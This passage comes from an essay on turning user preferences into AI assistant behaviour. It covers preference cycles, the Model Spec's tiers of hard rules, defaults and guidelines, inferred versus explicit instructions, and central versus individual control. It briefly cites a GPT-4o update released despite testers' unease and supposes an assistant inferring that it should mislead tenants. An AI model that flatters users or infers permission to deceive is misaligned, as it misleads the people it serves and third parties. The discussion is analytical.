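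That agreement is less reassuring because the model that did the ranking had already been trained on human preference data. OpenAI also had to infer general rules from people's rankings and comments, which reintroduced the ambiguity of teaching by example. Researchers and a model each proposed some of the rules, but nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

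Rankings can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose a third of users rank three reply styles, from best to worst, as formal, friendly, blunt. Another third rank them friendly, blunt, formal, and the rest rank them blunt, formal, friendly. Two-thirds then prefer formal to friendly, two-thirds prefer friendly to blunt, and two-thirds prefer blunt to formal, so whichever style the developer makes the default, there is another that two-thirds of users prefer.

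*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a social choice function, meaning a procedure that turns many people's stated preferences into one outcome. It points out that today's systems often ignore these preferences or give people no way to express them. Using models to summarize public comments would let more people take part, but the summaries may leave out the views that most need protecting. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that model-written summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the comments.

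### What users can change for themselves

OpenAI concedes that no single default will satisfy everyone, so it also lets people adjust the model's behavior within limits. It published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

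The system of permissions is older. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published that March, explains its three main parts:

| Kind of guidance | Example | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | Refusing to help make a bomb | Nothing; developers can't override them either |
| User-level defaults | Truthfulness and objectivity | Change them with an explicit instruction |
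| Guidelines | Tone and style | Change them explicitly, or by giving the model reason to infer a preference |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with its predecessor and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged except for one principle. Controlling the unintended consequences of the model's actions, such as deleting the wrong file, used to be a hard rule and is now a user-level default. Mowshowitz regrets this change, although it may make little difference in practice.

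Three rewrites from the manager can legitimately teach the assistant to write shorter replies, because length is a matter of style, but they shouldn't teach it to take a side. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. If the manager deleted a sentence admitting that a repair was late, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she wants it to mislead tenants.

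Her employer can restrict her further. Developers can set instructions for their own products within OpenAI's limits, and these take priority over a user's. According to KIberblick, a preference the model has inferred must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one. So if the company's instructions require an emergency number in every reply about gas, the model shouldn't drop it because she usually cuts replies short.

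This is a sensible way to handle ambiguity because it requires clearer evidence of what the user wants when a wrong guess would be more serious. But the Spec describes behavior OpenAI is aiming for, and the company says its models don't yet fully reflect it, so the manager's employer still needs to test whether the number appears.

### Who should have the last word?

One argument for giving people wide control is that they know things a central reviewer doesn't. Nobody at OpenAI has heard the lawyer's warning about apologies, so a reviewer there might reasonably mark the manager's version as less kind. People also want different things for good reasons, as the commenters' filters showed. In its March explanation, OpenAI argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad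 level".

Central reviewers can see harms that no individual can. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations. A manager who has 2,500 conversations a year would expect to see this once in 40 years, while a developer that handles a million a day could find ten cases in a day. Other harms exist only in the aggregate. Helping someone persuade a neighbor to vote is ordinary, but allowing an assistant to give that help could also support mass manipulation. OpenAI weighed that risk when it reviewed the public's proposals, because people judging one reply at a time had no reason to consider it.

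A developer with the data can still miss the problem, however. OpenAI had a large testing program and expert testers who were uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but it still released it. Central reviewers' mistakes reach everyone at once, whereas the manager's stay mostly within her buildings. A company also benefits when people enjoy its product, which can make favorable ratings harder to question.

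I think people should be free to change their own assistants' style and habits, within hard rules that protect others, but should have to test a correction before extending it to other people. This would settle most cases, since a bad lesson about email length does limited damage and the person who taught it can delete it.

This approach works less well when many people make the same reasonable correction. Suppose 100,000 property managers each teach their assistants never to admit fault. Each manager may be following good legal advice, and each assistant may pass its tests, but their tenants would find it harder to learn who was responsible for a collapsed ceiling. A developer could see this pattern even though no single manager could, but preventing it would mean overriding the managers' legal advice.
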